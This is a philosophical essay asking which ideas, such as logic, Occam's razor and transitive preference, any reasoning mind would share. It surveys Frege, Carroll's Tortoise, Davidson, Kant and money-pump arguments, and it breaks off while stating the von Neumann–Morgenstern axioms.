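# How far philosophy depends on human psychology, and which parts any reasoning mind would reach

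## The question and the terms it needs

Human beings wrote all the philosophy we have, so the whole subject comes from one kind of mind. Philosophers, cognitive scientists and astronomers have asked how much of it a differently built mind would also produce, and how much exists only because human brains work as they do. The answer seems to vary from idea to idea. An alien mathematician would presumably accept that 7 is prime. It is much less clear that the alien would have a concept of justice, find free will puzzling, or rank its options transitively (preferring A to C whenever it preferred A to B and B to C).

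Even for numbers, the evidence is thin. Some comes from honeybees, whose ancestors split from ours more than 600 million years ago. *Can we use bees as a model of intelligent alien life*, an article in Monash Lens, describes its researchers' experiments between 2016 and 2024, in which free-flying bees rewarded with sugar water learned to add and subtract one, sort quantities into odd and even, and order quantities, including zero. This is some reason to think that number is not peculiar to humans. But people set the tasks, both species live on the same planet, and adding one is much simpler than understanding prime numbers. The researchers leave open whether other species would develop their own approaches to mathematics, rather like dialects.

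### Truths, concepts, problems and rules

A mind might share any of four things with human beings, and it could share one without the others.

Truths depend least on human psychology. The number 7 is prime whether or not anyone has noticed. But a truth can hold everywhere without everyone discovering it. In *Aliens might not have the same physics as us*, the physicist Daniel Whiteson accepts that the data support Newton's idea that the same laws govern apples and the moon, but says that physicists who expect every civilisation to discover those laws are extrapolating from human science, the only example they have.

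To state a truth, a mind also needs concepts, and minds with the same abilities may have different ones. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on the inner workings of language models, treats human cognition as only a partial measure of what a mind can represent. The paper also discusses "alien" scientific hypotheses, which human researchers would be unlikely to think of but could understand and test once stated. A concept that humans could not understand at all would be a deeper difference.

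Colin McGinn, in *Earth Philosophy*, holds that science may vary from planet to planet while the problems of philosophy stay the same. Scott Bakker, whose view the blog Conscious Entities (2015) summarises, also expects aliens to have our puzzles, because evolution would leave them as ignorant of their own workings as people are. But a mind that could inspect each of its decisions from start to finish might agree with a human philosopher about every cause and every choice and still see nothing puzzling in free will.

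Rules of reasoning and choice are another category. One is Occam's razor, the advice to prefer the simpler of two explanations that fit the facts equally well. Another is transitivity, which requires anyone who prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Knowing a truth about a rule is different from following it. An alien could prove every theorem of human decision theory and still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so agreement about mathematics, the easiest kind of agreement to imagine, does not guarantee agreement about choice.

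### How strong is the claim?

Minds with different origins converge when they arrive at the same idea, value or rule. A prediction of convergence can mean that every possible mind must reach the idea, or only that most minds formed by evolution or training will. It can also mean that a mind would reach the idea after idealised reflection, which is thinking its values through with full information, no errors and unlimited time.

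A single counterexample refutes a claim about every possible mind, even a hypothetical one, if it is coherent and is a mind. A philosopher can always defend the claim by denying that the counterexample is a mind. A claim about most minds can still be true if there are exceptions. Marvin Minsky makes this weaker kind of claim in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985). He argues that shared limits on space, time and materials will lead evolving minds to arithmetic and to the notions of thing, cause and goal, though he calls his own arguments "very weak".

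The claim about reflection differs from the other two in more than strength. Evolution could lead nearly all minds to make the same mistake, which they would then correct on reflection. Unlimited reflection could also lead them all to a conclusion that no actual mind has time to reach. Nobody can observe unlimited reflection, so experiments provide only indirect evidence about this claim. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith thinks it plausible that some of philosophy, especially ethics, depends on contingent facts about humans, and that all rational beings are more likely to converge in science and mathematics.

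### Preference and transitivity

Transitivity is a good test case because theorists can state it exactly. An agent prefers one option to another when it ranks the first higher and that ranking guides its choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller choosing between holidays in Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff. If she prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, transitivity requires her to prefer Cardiff to Amsterdam. If she prefers Amsterdam to Cardiff, her preferences are cyclic, and whichever city she picks, there is another she likes better.

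Completeness is a separate requirement. For any two cities, a traveller must either prefer one or be indifferent, which means ranking them equally. If she cannot say how Bangkok compares with Cardiff, and doesn't rank them equally either, her preferences have a gap.

In symbols, let X ≽ Y mean that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y. Then for any options X, Y and Z:

- Completeness: X ≽ Y or Y ≽ X.
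- Transitivity: if X ≽ Y and Y ≽ Z, then X ≽ Z.

The agent strictly prefers X to Y when X ≽ Y holds and Y ≽ X does not. It is indifferent when both hold.

A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers and equally ranked options get equal numbers. For the transitive traveller, we could assign 3 to Cardiff, 2 to Bangkok and 1 to Amsterdam. We could also use 100, 2 and 1, because only the order of the numbers matters. For any finite set of options, such a function exists exactly when the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. We can build one by counting, for each option, how many options the agent ranks no higher than it, including itself. If X ≽ Y, then by transitivity every option ranked no higher than Y is also ranked no higher than X, so X's count is at least as large as Y's.

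Numbers can't represent cyclic preferences. Cardiff's number would have to be higher than Bangkok's, Bangkok's higher than Amsterdam's, and Amsterdam's higher than Cardiff's, which would make Cardiff's number higher than itself. Numbers also can't represent gaps, where a person neither prefers one option to the other nor is indifferent between them, because any two numbers are either equal or one is higher.

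A theorist needs lotteries to measure how much the traveller prefers one city to another. Suppose she is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If she values a lottery by the average utility of its prizes, weighted by their chances, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale from 0 for Amsterdam to 1 for Cardiff.

Scholars disagree about what a preference is. Some economists hold the "revealed preference" view, on which preferences simply represent choice behaviour. An agent's preferences are then always complete, meaning they cover every pair of options, because the agent always picks something in the end. Most philosophers take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice, and an agent may have no judgement about some pairs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* gives the example of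 a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. The dispute matters for unfamiliar minds because an observer can record the choices of an octopus, for example, without knowing whether it makes judgements at all.

### Transitivity as an approximation

An approximation is a simple rule or concept that a limited mind uses in place of something that would take too much effort to work out exactly. Calling transitivity an approximation can mean that agents follow it only roughly, or that theorists assume it to keep their models simple.

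The classic example of someone following transitivity only roughly is a drinker faced with a row of 1,000 cups of coffee. The first cup has no sugar, and each cup after it has one more grain than the last. The drinker likes her coffee unsweetened but cannot taste the difference a single grain makes, so she ranks each cup equally with the next. If her rankings were transitive, she would also rank the first and last cups equally, but she prefers the first.

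Strict preferences can form a cycle for a related reason. In another example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a buyer compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each holding a red, a blue and a green ball. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, the other two colours seem equally attractive to her. Such cases show that people may have cyclic preferences. Whether an ideally rational agent could have them is a further question, because the cycle may result from the buyer's limited ability to tell colours apart or from some other human limit.

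Exact consistency would also take a lot of computation. A thousand options form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million triples, and any of those triples could contain a cycle. In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) notes that a mind with infinite computing power could try every solution to a problem, while a limited mind has to rely on simplifications that are good enough. For instance, an agent could store one rough score for each option and always choose the option with the higher score. Its choices would then be transitive without any checking, although the scores might be poor guides to what it would want if it considered the options more carefully.

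Theorists have their own reasons to simplify. According to *rationality preferences and utility theory*, a chapter from Cambridge University Press, economics uses many of the same generalisations both to describe how people choose and to advise them how they ought to, and its simplest model is ordinal utility theory, which records only the order of preferences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory describes ongoing disputes over completeness and transitivity, then assumes both in order to proceed.

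If transitivity is a standard that humans fall short of, minds with more time and memory should come closer to it. But if it is mainly a convenience, a mind with different limits might have found a different convenience.

### The space of possible minds

"Other minds" here includes possible minds as well as existing ones. The philosopher Aaron Sloman introduced the phrase "the space of possible minds" in 1984. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan (2018) explains that this space includes the animals of Earth, extraterrestrials, creatures that could have evolved but never did, and every artificial intelligence that someone might build. Sloman expected the space to have many discontinuities, rather than a smooth scale or a single line between things with minds and things without. He divided it by whether a system is capable of logical inference, among other properties, so on his scheme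 a mind need not have that ability.

Yampolskiy makes the idea more precise by treating minds as programs. Each program is a string of binary digits, and therefore a whole number, so possible minds form a countable set. He argues that the set is also infinite, because a mind whose favourite number is N can be copied with the favourite changed to N + 1, and this can be repeated for ever. But minds that differ only in their favourite number could agree about ethics and logic, so an infinity of minds need not contain much variety in philosophy. Yampolskiy also cites Eliezer Yudkowsky's well-known map, in which all humans occupy a tiny circle in a corner of a huge expanse, though nobody has measured those proportions.

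Sampling possible minds can't settle the question either. Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, shows that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial behavioural property, and Yampolskiy takes being a mind to be such a property. It is also impossible to draw from an infinite list so that every item has the same chance, because equal chances would add up to zero or infinity rather than to one. "Most possible minds" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies a process that produces minds, such as evolution or training.

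The minds we can study are also a poor sample. Earth's animals share ancestors and a planet, and in *The space of minds* the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy describes animal intelligence as a single point, or a little cloud, in the space of possible minds, produced by one very specific kind of optimisation. *Cognition spaces* (2026) attempts to map natural, artificial and hybrid systems, and some regions of its map are crowded while others are empty. An empty region may represent a kind of mind that physics or evolution rules out, or one that engineers haven't built yet.

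Imagination does not fill the gaps very well. In *Imagining the Alien*, the astronomer S. G. Djorgovski (2025) surveys centuries of invented extraterrestrials and finds that they are mostly modelled on human beings. Examples include gods who dressed like their worshippers and the furry, bat-winged people who a New York newspaper claimed in 1835 lived on the Moon. He suspects that this pattern reflects a limit of the human mind, and accepts that only mathematics, physics, chemistry and information theory may be universal.

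### Graham's "alien truth"

In *Alien Truth*, the essayist and programmer Paul Graham (2022) proposes that philosophy look for the truths, beyond those of mathematics and physics, that humans would share with other intelligent life. His examples are that a controlled experiment entitles one to more belief in the hypothesis it tests, that practice brings improvement, and Occam's razor. He would not bet either way on whether justice belongs on the list. Because he is setting a target for inquiry, not predicting what aliens think, he advises keeping any idea that might plausibly matter to them. He adds that artificial intelligence may one day allow a stricter test, if it turns out that nobody can build an intelligent system that does without Occam's razor.

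This has some appeal as a cure for parochialism, since it makes a philosopher ask whether each idea depends on being human. But Graham defends his examples on the grounds that nothing about them seems specifically human, and Djorgovski's survey gives reason to distrust such impressions. One example, the idea that practice helps, may not be universal, since a mind that copied finished skills from another might never have occasion to learn it. The examples also mix different kinds of shared content, since Occam's razor is a rule and justice is a concept. Agreement between two species also wouldn't prove an idea true, because similar pressures could lead both to share an illusion as easily as a truth.

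### What could count as evidence

With no sample to draw, the case for or against convergence has to come from several partial sources.

- A priori argument can at best show that anything without a certain feature would not count as reasoning or preferring at all.
- Formal arguments about exploitation can at best show that an agent with cyclic preferences would lose by them under stated conditions. The best known is the money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it worse off for certain.
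- Models of search and selection can at best show which ideas a particular process tends to produce, if the process resembles the model.
- Choice experiments with people and other organisms can at best show how closely some evolved minds follow a rule.
- Artificial systems can at best show what a mind with a different build does, and agreement with humans counts for less when the system learned from human writing.
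- Surveys of intuitions, the judgements about cases that seem right before any argument, can at best show how far human beings agree. Wide disagreement within one species would make agreement among all minds hard to believe.
- Arguments about moral reflection can at best show where minds would end up given certain starting points and a certain way of reflecting.

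## What a mind must accept to count as reasoning

An a priori argument needs no observations, so it can cover minds that nobody has observed. It usually rests on a constitutive claim, the claim that whatever lacks a certain feature would not count as reasoning or preferring. Similarly, we don't need to survey chess players on other planets to know that their bishops move diagonally, because with any other rule they would be playing a different game.

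René Descartes held the opposite view of logic. Conant (1991), in *The Search for Logically Alien Thought*, contrasts him with Thomas Aquinas, who had said that God can do everything possible, but that a contradiction is not possible because no intellect could conceive it. Descartes thought this limited God's power. He wrote that God could have made contradictions true but gave human beings minds that cannot conceive of it. Logic is then necessary only for creatures built as we are. Conant points out that if we replace God with innate tendencies, this becomes psychologism, the view that logic describes how human beings happen to think. In an evolutionary version, natural selection gave us brains that reject contradictions and might have given other creatures different brains.

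This humility has some support. It once seemed self-evident that nobody could return to their starting point by travelling in a straight line, but physicists later adopted a geometry of space in which this is possible. The philosopher Hilary Putnam concluded that it can be rational to doubt any truth. As Conant recounts, Putnam later made an exception for one very weak principle, that not every statement is both true and false. He thought no rational argument could overturn it, because arguing already relies on it.

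### Frege's logical aliens

The German logician Gottlob Frege attacked psychologism in the introduction to *The Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893). Not everyone who brought psychology into logic held a pure form of psychologism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, John Stuart Mill gave at least three accounts of how the psychology of reasoning contributes to the art of reasoning, and in one of them the two are largely separate.

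Frege's basic distinction is between being true and being taken to be true. "People in 1893 cannot regard an object as different from itself" is a claim about people at a particular time. "Every object is identical with itself" doesn't mention people or a time, and it could be true even if everyone thought it false. Frege then imagined beings whose laws of thought contradicted ours, and called their condition a "hitherto unknown type of madness". A believer in psychologism could only report that one set of laws holds for them and another for us, but Frege wanted to ask who was right.

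*The Reasoning of Other Cultures and Past Cultures* (Broadview Press, 2011) raises doubt about whether we can imagine a tribe whose laws conflict with "If A and B, then A" or "2 + 1 = 3", and who act accordingly. Suppose a herder receives two sheep, then one more, and announces that he has four. He may have miscounted, or his word "four" may mean three. If he sets out three buckets for his sheep and doesn't look for a missing one, we have good reason to translate the word as "three", and on that translation his arithmetic agrees with ours.

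Conant draws a dilemma from Frege's case. Suppose an alien utters a sentence that we translate as "this stone is not identical with itself". If the alien is denying what we assert, the two judgements cannot both be true. That is a logical relation, so in finding a disagreement we have already treated the alien as sharing some of our logic. If we refuse to say how its judgement bears on ours, we know only that it makes different noises, which Conant compares to the moos of two cows that differ without disagreeing. The noises alone give us no reason to think that the alien reasons differently, or that it reasons at all.

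The dilemma works, but it establishes only a minimal logic. Two speakers can disagree as long as asserting one thing rules out something else, and that requires little more than Putnam's weak principle. Frege also held that every genuine thought is either true or false, but mathematicians who follow L. E. J. Brouwer do not assume this, and they still prove theorems and argue with their colleagues.

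Thinking also cannot require perfect logic, because humans think and all of them make logical mistakes. Scholars disagree about how much logic Frege thought it required. *Logic, Judgment, and Inference* (2018) interprets him as allowing for illogical thought, partly because he saw logic as a standard for thinking rather than a description of it. The article also considers the philosopher Joan Weiner's argument that he should have rejected this possibility. A sensible middle position is that a thinker must be responsive to logic. Someone who contradicts herself but sees a problem when a friend points it out is still reasoning. It is much harder to say that a creature is reasoning if contradictions never make any difference to it.

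Conant finds a further problem in the conclusion itself. "Illogical thought is impossible" seems to describe something and then rule it out. But to understand the description well enough to deny it, we would have to grasp what an illogical thought would be, and according to the argument there is nothing to grasp. Following his reading of Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Tractatus*, Conant concludes that our words have failed to describe a possibility, not that we have run into a limit on thought. If he is right, "no alien thinks illogically", unlike "no alien travels faster than light", does not describe something that aliens cannot do. The question remains open. Spinelli, in *Sofia Miguens (Ed.): The Logical Alien*, reviews a 1,069-page collection that he describes as, in one way, a commentary on Conant's essay.

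### Carroll's tortoise

Frege's aliens reject a law of logic. The Tortoise imagined by Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, accepts everything that Achilles puts to him and still won't draw the conclusion. He begins by granting two statements about a triangle:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other.
- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same thing.

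The Tortoise does not yet accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other, and he challenges Achilles to force him to accept it by logic. Achilles asks him to grant (C), that if premises A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants it, has Achilles write it down, and asks why he must accept Z now. Achilles then needs him to grant (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise grants that too. Months later they are still adding steps, and the notebook contains a thousand and one. Carroll published the dialogue in the journal *Mind* in 1895. Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, report that nobody replied to it in Carroll's lifetime, though philosophers now treat it as a classic.

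Achilles keeps supplying premises, but the Tortoise lacks the practice of drawing a conclusion from them. Peter Winch wrote that learning to infer "is learning to do something" (quoted in Fandom's *What the tortoise said to achilles*).

A mind with no rule of inference could therefore store every truth of logic as a sentence and never conclude anything. No argument could help it, because an argument would only give it more sentences to store. It would have to get its first rule some other way, such as by inheritance, training or construction. This shows that a reasoner needs some rule, but not which one. A mind that could not infer "Q" from "P" and "if P, then Q" might still infer it from "P" and "either not P, or Q".

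Believing that preferences should be transitive is likewise different from having transitive preferences. An alien that accepted the rule could still prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and an agent that always chose the option with the highest stored score would follow the rule without any belief about it. So an unfamiliar mind's claims about a rule would be weak evidence of whether it followed the rule.

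### Davidson's argument about preference

The philosopher Donald Davidson applied the constitutive strategy to preference. In essays of the 1970s, including "Psychology as Philosophy", he argued that coherence is a condition of having preferences at all. His early work made a milder claim. *Outlines of a Formal Theory of Value* (Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes, 1955) sets out formal conditions that a rational chooser must meet, and on that approach a person with cyclic preferences has preferences but is irrational. In *Davidson's Views on Psychology as a Science*, Suppes recalls the experiments on decision making that he and Davidson ran together, and says that their views of psychology have since diverged.

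Davidson's argument goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody observes a preference directly. We see a walker take the left-hand path and infer that she prefers what lies that way.
2. One choice fits many explanations. She may want water and believe there is a well on the left, or fear dogs and believe there is one on the right. We therefore have to work out her beliefs and preferences together.
3. To narrow the possibilities, we must assume that her attitudes mostly fit together and that her beliefs are mostly true. Without this assumption, endless combinations of strange beliefs and strange wants would explain her behaviour equally well.
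4. Each preference we ascribe to her therefore depends on the rest of the pattern. We have reason to say that she prefers water to shade if this helps to make sense of many other things she does.
5. If her choices ran in circles everywhere, no ranking would make sense of them, and we would have no ground for ascribing preferences to her at all.

Davidson compared preference with length. If one rod seemed longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would suspect that the ruler was faulty or doubt that we were measuring length. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson* lists the claim that no strict laws connect mental events with physical ones among his leading themes. His view of interpretation is part of the case for that claim, since an interpreter looks for coherence and a physicist does not.

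Adrian Piper similarly concludes in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self* that someone who likes an option most at one moment and least at the next has no genuine preference. But *The Utility-Maximizing Model of Rationality*, a chapter of the same book, also raises a difficulty. Cyril chooses F over G, then G over H, then H over F. An observer could call him inconsistent or, more charitably, suppose that he changed his mind before the last choice. If observers may always suppose this, no record of choices can reveal a cycle, and transitivity holds only because it rules nothing out. The requirement has content only if we limit how often people can be said to change their minds. If Cyril repeats this cycle two hundred times, a change of mind is no longer a good explanation.

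### How much transitivity the argument secures

Davidson's argument requires only a rough overall pattern, so it allows for local failures. Experimenters have recorded cycles in human choices, but nobody concludes from them that people have no preferences.

To see how rough the pattern may be, suppose we watch a creature make all 45 pairwise choices among ten options. Suppose that 44 of the choices fit a single ranking from first to tenth, but the creature takes the tenth option over the first. This one reversal turns eight of the 120 possible triples into cycles, one for each option ranked between the first and tenth. The ranking still predicts the other 44 choices, so we have good reason to ascribe it to the creature and treat the odd choice as a lapse.

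Now suppose the creature settles each pair by tossing a coin. On average, only 30 of the 120 triples will be cyclic. No set of choices among ten options can produce more than 40 cyclic triples. A triple has no cycle exactly when one of its options beats the other two, and an option that wins *w* of its comparisons beats both others in *w*(*w* − 1)/2 triples. The number of triples without a cycle is smallest when the 45 wins are spread as evenly as possible, with five options winning five times and five winning four times, which gives 5 × 10 + 5 × 6 = 80.

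So at least two-thirds of the triples will be in order whatever the creature does, and any creature will count as "mostly transitive" in this sense. The relevant test is whether some ranking predicts the creature's choices clearly better than chance, and Davidson's argument doesn't settle how much better the predictions must be.

Cyclic choices can also be orderly. For example, an animal might compare shelters for warmth, dryness and safety, and always take the one that is better on at least two of the three.

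| Shelter | Warmth | Dryness | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | worst | middle | best |
| Q | middle | best | worst |
| R | best | worst | middle |

The animal chooses shelter Q over P, R over Q, and P over R. An observer who knew its rule could predict every choice, though no ranking of the shelters would fit them all. Davidson could reply that the animal's attitudes are coherent because it consistently prefers warmer to colder, drier to wetter and safer to more dangerous. This reply is fair, but it weakens the conclusion, because interpretation then requires some coherence among a creature's attitudes but not necessarily transitive preferences among the options it chooses between.

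### Kant on rational beings as such

Immanuel Kant took the strategy much further. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he held that the command not to lie binds every rational being, human or not. Such a being acts on principles and can ask whether it could will that everyone act on them. A principle of making false promises whenever convenient fails this test, because if everyone followed it, nobody would believe promises. Kant meant the argument to work without any facts about human nature. In a passage that Conant quotes, Kant says that basing logic on psychology is as absurd as taking morality from life.

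This is a much bigger step than the one from disagreement to shared logic. A creature might revise its beliefs whenever it noticed a contradiction and still not care whether others could act on its principles. Even if Kant is right about what binds rational beings, they might not comply, so his argument does not show that different minds would converge in ethics.

### What follows about actual minds

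Barry Stroud's "Transcendental Arguments" (1968) raised a general difficulty for arguments of this kind, which try to show that we could not think or speak unless something were true. Stroud objected that they often show only that we could not think or speak unless we *believed* it, and an indispensable belief can still be false. The objection applies directly to Davidson. Perhaps we cannot interpret a creature without finding it coherent, but that is a fact about interpretation. A creature whose preferences were circular might look to us as if it had no preferences.

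Davidson can answer that there are no hidden wants of this kind, because a creature's preferences are just what a well-informed interpreter would find. But preference then depends on what interpreters can do, and the only interpreters we know are human. If the interpreter has to be human, the argument ties preference to human psychology, which it was supposed to avoid. If any possible interpreter counts, we need to know what other minds could find coherent, which is close to the question we began with.

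In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) make a related complaint about externalist theories of meaning, which explain what a word or thought is about by its connections to the world outside the thinker. They argue that the existing theories are modelled too closely on human beings. Their main example is an imaginary neural network, SmartCredit, that gives a mortgage applicant a score of 550. The bank cannot tell the applicant what the numbers in the middle of the network mean, if they mean anything. Cappelen and Dever start from the idea that the network's outputs are about risk because of its causal history. If that is right, we could say what a system's output means without first finding a coherent set of beliefs and preferences behind it, which Davidson's interpreter has to do.

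Philosophers' imagined aliens are also too much like us, because each is a human being with one thing changed. Frege's aliens make judgements we can compare with our own, Carroll's Tortoise speaks English and admires Euclid, and the usual chooser with cyclic preferences is otherwise an ordinary shopper. A mind with nothing like sentences, or with no division between beliefs and wants, would be a more serious test, but the arguments include no account of what such a mind would be like.

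They do allow us to say that it is not a thinker, but this settles only how to use the word "thinker". It might still build shelters, avoid danger or compete with us for materials, and we would have to study it or the process that produced it to predict what it would do. The constitutive argument supports only the conditional claim that if something asserts, denies and argues, it shares at least a little of our logic. We can't infer from it how many minds do these things.

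Thomas Nagel defends a stronger conclusion about logic in *The Last Word* (1997). Suppose someone says that logic may be only a human habit, because evolution shaped our brains and could have shaped others differently. Her argument relies on its logic being valid, not merely on people finding it convincing. If she stops trusting that logic, she loses her reason for doubting it. Nagel holds that we cannot step outside all reasoning to see that it is a local custom. This is a good answer to Stroud for the simplest logical principles, since nobody can work through the thought that they are indispensable but false without using them.

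The answer defends the truth of those principles but doesn't show that other minds will recognise them. It also doesn't apply to transitivity of preference. A philosopher can work out how an agent with cyclic preferences would behave, and wonder whether anything is wrong with it, without relying on the transitivity of her own preferences. Showing that every agent should avoid cycles requires a different kind of argument, such as the money pump.

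## Whether the money-pump argument binds every agent

Even if we can ascribe cyclic preferences to an agent, we might still think them a mistake because they can cost her money. Davidson, McKinsey and Suppes (1955) illustrated this with a story they credited to Norman Dalkey, and Gustafsson retells it in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022). A university offers an academic a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because each time the prestige matters more to her than $500. But she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship, because $1,000 matters more to her than the prestige. The dean charges her $20 to move to the assistant post, $20 to move from there to the associate post, and $20 to return to the full professorship. She ends up with the contract she started with and $60 less.

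Suppose an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay one unit of money to swap what she has for anything she prefers.

| Trade | She gives up | She receives | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | A | 0 |
| First | A | C | 1 |
| Second | C | B | 2 |
| Third | B | A | 3 |

She could have kept A for nothing by refusing every offer. If the trader carries on, each further round costs her another 3.

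### What the pump assumes

The example works only if several things are true of the agent and her surroundings:

- She acts on each preference whenever she gets the chance.
- Each preference is worth at least 1 to her. Gustafsson argues that anyone who prefers one thing to another must prefer it by some margin, and so would pay something for it.
- She wants money, and goes on valuing it in the same way however much she has already paid. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as one of two crucial assumptions. The other is that money can combine with the options at all, so that "C and 1 poorer" is itself something she can rank.
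- Her preferences stay fixed, and past trades do not affect them. The LessWrong post *a confusion about preference orderings* points out that this requires fairly coarse preferences, which ignore how she came by what she holds.
- She treats each offer as if it were the last.
- She meets a trader who knows her preferences, has B and C to offer, and keeps coming back.

The money-pump argument works with any resource the agent cares about, not only money. An agent that doesn't mind losing the resource has no reason to avoid being pumped.

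### Looking ahead

The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that people can see what is coming. Someone who notices the pattern "need not act as if he wore blinders", in a line that Rabinowicz, in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), quotes. We can check this by letting the agent know all three offers in advance and reason from the last one to the first, a method called backward induction:

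1. At the third offer she would hold B, having paid 2. She would pay 1 more for A, because she prefers A to B.
2. Accepting the second offer would therefore leave her with A, 3 poorer. Refusing it would leave her with C, 1 poorer. She prefers C to A and would also have more money, so she would refuse.
3. Accepting the first offer would therefore leave her with C, 1 poorer, and refusing it would leave her with A. To her, C is worth the extra 1, so she accepts.

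She makes the first trade, refuses the second, and ends up with something she prefers to what she had. The pump has failed.

Rabinowicz had once accepted this conclusion, but in 1997 he found a pump that foresight doesn't stop. The trader repeats any offer the agent refuses. A simplified version has three rounds, and only the last swap, from B back to A, costs money. In the third round she would accept whatever the trader offered, because every swap brings her something she prefers. If she reaches the second round holding C, accepting B would lead to A less 1 and refusing would lead to B, so she would accept. If she reaches it still holding A, accepting C would lead to B and refusing would lead to C, so she would also accept. In the first round, therefore, accepting leads to A less 1 and refusing leads to B. She prefers A less 1, so she makes all three trades, even though she knows from the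 start how they will end.

This reasoning has a weak point. It depends on what the agent would do after refusing the first offer, which by the same reasoning would be a mistake. Someone who has just made a mistake might stop trusting herself to choose well later. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by having the trader ask for money at the beginning. He makes up to three offers to an agent who holds A, and accepting any of them ends the dealings:

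1. Pay 1 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B.
3. Swap A for C.

Suppose it were rational to refuse the first two offers. The agent would still trust herself to choose rationally at the third, where she would expect to take C. But she prefers B to C, so refusing the second offer was irrational. Now suppose it were rational to refuse only the first. She would then take B at the second offer, but she prefers A less 1 to B, so refusing the first was irrational too. She therefore accepts the first offer and pays 1 to keep what she already had. This reasoning requires no assumption about what she would do after a mistake.

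The loss can be large. Suppose she keeps each preference even when the preferred option costs a cent more, however much she has already paid. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz extend the list to more than 100 million offers, each costing a cent more than the one after it. The first offer is to pay $1,000,000.02 and keep A, and backward induction leads her to accept it.

### Ways of refusing to pay

Schick had another reply, which also works against the newer pumps. The agent may prefer A less 1 to B and still prefer B to "A less 1, when I could have had A for nothing". If so, she refuses to pay. Gustafsson answers that if we may describe outcomes as finely as we like, no series of choices could break a rule of preference. He treats two outcomes as different only if it would be rational to care about the difference, and he thinks it is irrational to care about being pumped as such, because a lost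 opportunity is a sunk cost. This claim about what is worth caring about goes well beyond consistency. A mind that cared about the history of its possessions could reject the claim and avoid being pumped.

In *Exploiting Cyclic Preference*, Ahmed (2016) defends a policy of self-regulation. As Gustafsson describes it, the agent avoids, where she can, any option that might lead, through choices she would allow herself, to a result she would reject if she compared all the possible results at once. If she had to choose among A, A less 1, B and C, she would never pick A less 1, because A is better than it and better than everything it beats. So she refuses to pay at the start.

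Gustafsson's answer in *Money-Pump Arguments* includes a pump that uses chance. The agent holds a ticket that gives her A, B or C with equal probability. The trader announces that after the draw he will offer, for a fee of 2, to swap her prize for one she prefers: C if she has A, A if she has B, or B if she has C. She knows that she will accept, but before the draw she can see that the swaps would leave her with the same chances of A, B and C and 2 less money. The trader offers to cancel the later offer for 1, so she pays him 1 to keep a ticket that was already hers. Self-regulation doesn't help, because she would have rejected both of the results she can now reach in favour of the free ticket.

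Isaac Levi's work suggests a doubt about the agent's foresight. He held that nobody can predict an act while still deliberating about whether to do it. If the agent controls her later choices now, she cannot make the predictions about them that backward induction requires. If she does not control them, she never had the option of keeping A for free, and paying 1 may be the best she can do. Gustafsson concedes that the payment seems rational given her preferences. He criticizes the preferences instead, because their cyclic structure prevents her from keeping A for free.

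Another response is resolute choice, which Edward McClennen defended. The agent decides at the start to refuse every offer, and then sticks to the plan. Gustafsson examines six versions and rejects them all as answers to the argument. If she follows the plan while preferring to abandon it, he thinks she is irrational at that moment. If she changes her preferences to fit the plan, she has had to give up the original ones, which was the argument's conclusion. If she makes herself unable to deviate, she has used an option that the original problem didn't include, and that option could have drawbacks of its own.

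Rabinowicz, who invented the pump, accepts that a trader can use it to exploit an agent with cyclic preferences and foresight, but denies that this alone shows her preferences to be irrational. He suggests that rationality applies to actions one at a time, not to whole series of them. On that view, each choice might be rational even though the series leaves her worse off.

Most of this dispute is about what counts as rational, but whether agents would actually lose anything matters more for predicting what other minds are like. Ahmed says that self-regulating agents escape exploitation even if backward induction shows them to be irrational. Gustafsson replies, correctly, that this is irrelevant to his question, but it is highly relevant here. A machine that carried out stored plans exactly, or an animal that never gave up what it held, could keep its cyclic preferences without losing resources.

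Money-pump arguments may also prove too much, because they seem to count against simply preferring more money to less. A trader could offer an agent with this preference ever larger sums in an endless series, on the condition that anyone who accepts every offer must return all the money and pay a penalty. The agent seems to have a reason to accept each offer, and so to lose money. Gustafsson replies that accepting them all cannot be rational, because she can foresee the penalty. But he only sketches where she should stop, and in that sketch she walks away at the start, giving up a gain she could have had for certain.

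### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Writers on rational choice often mention money pumps together with a theorem that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. It concerns preferences over lotteries. Write pX + (1 − p)Z for a lottery with probability p of X and probability 1 − p of Z, and X ≻ Y when the agent strictly prefers X to Y. Two of the axioms are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries. The other two are:

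- Independence: if X ≻ Y, then pX + (1 − p)Z ≻ pY + (1 − p)Z, for any Z and any p above 0 and below 1.
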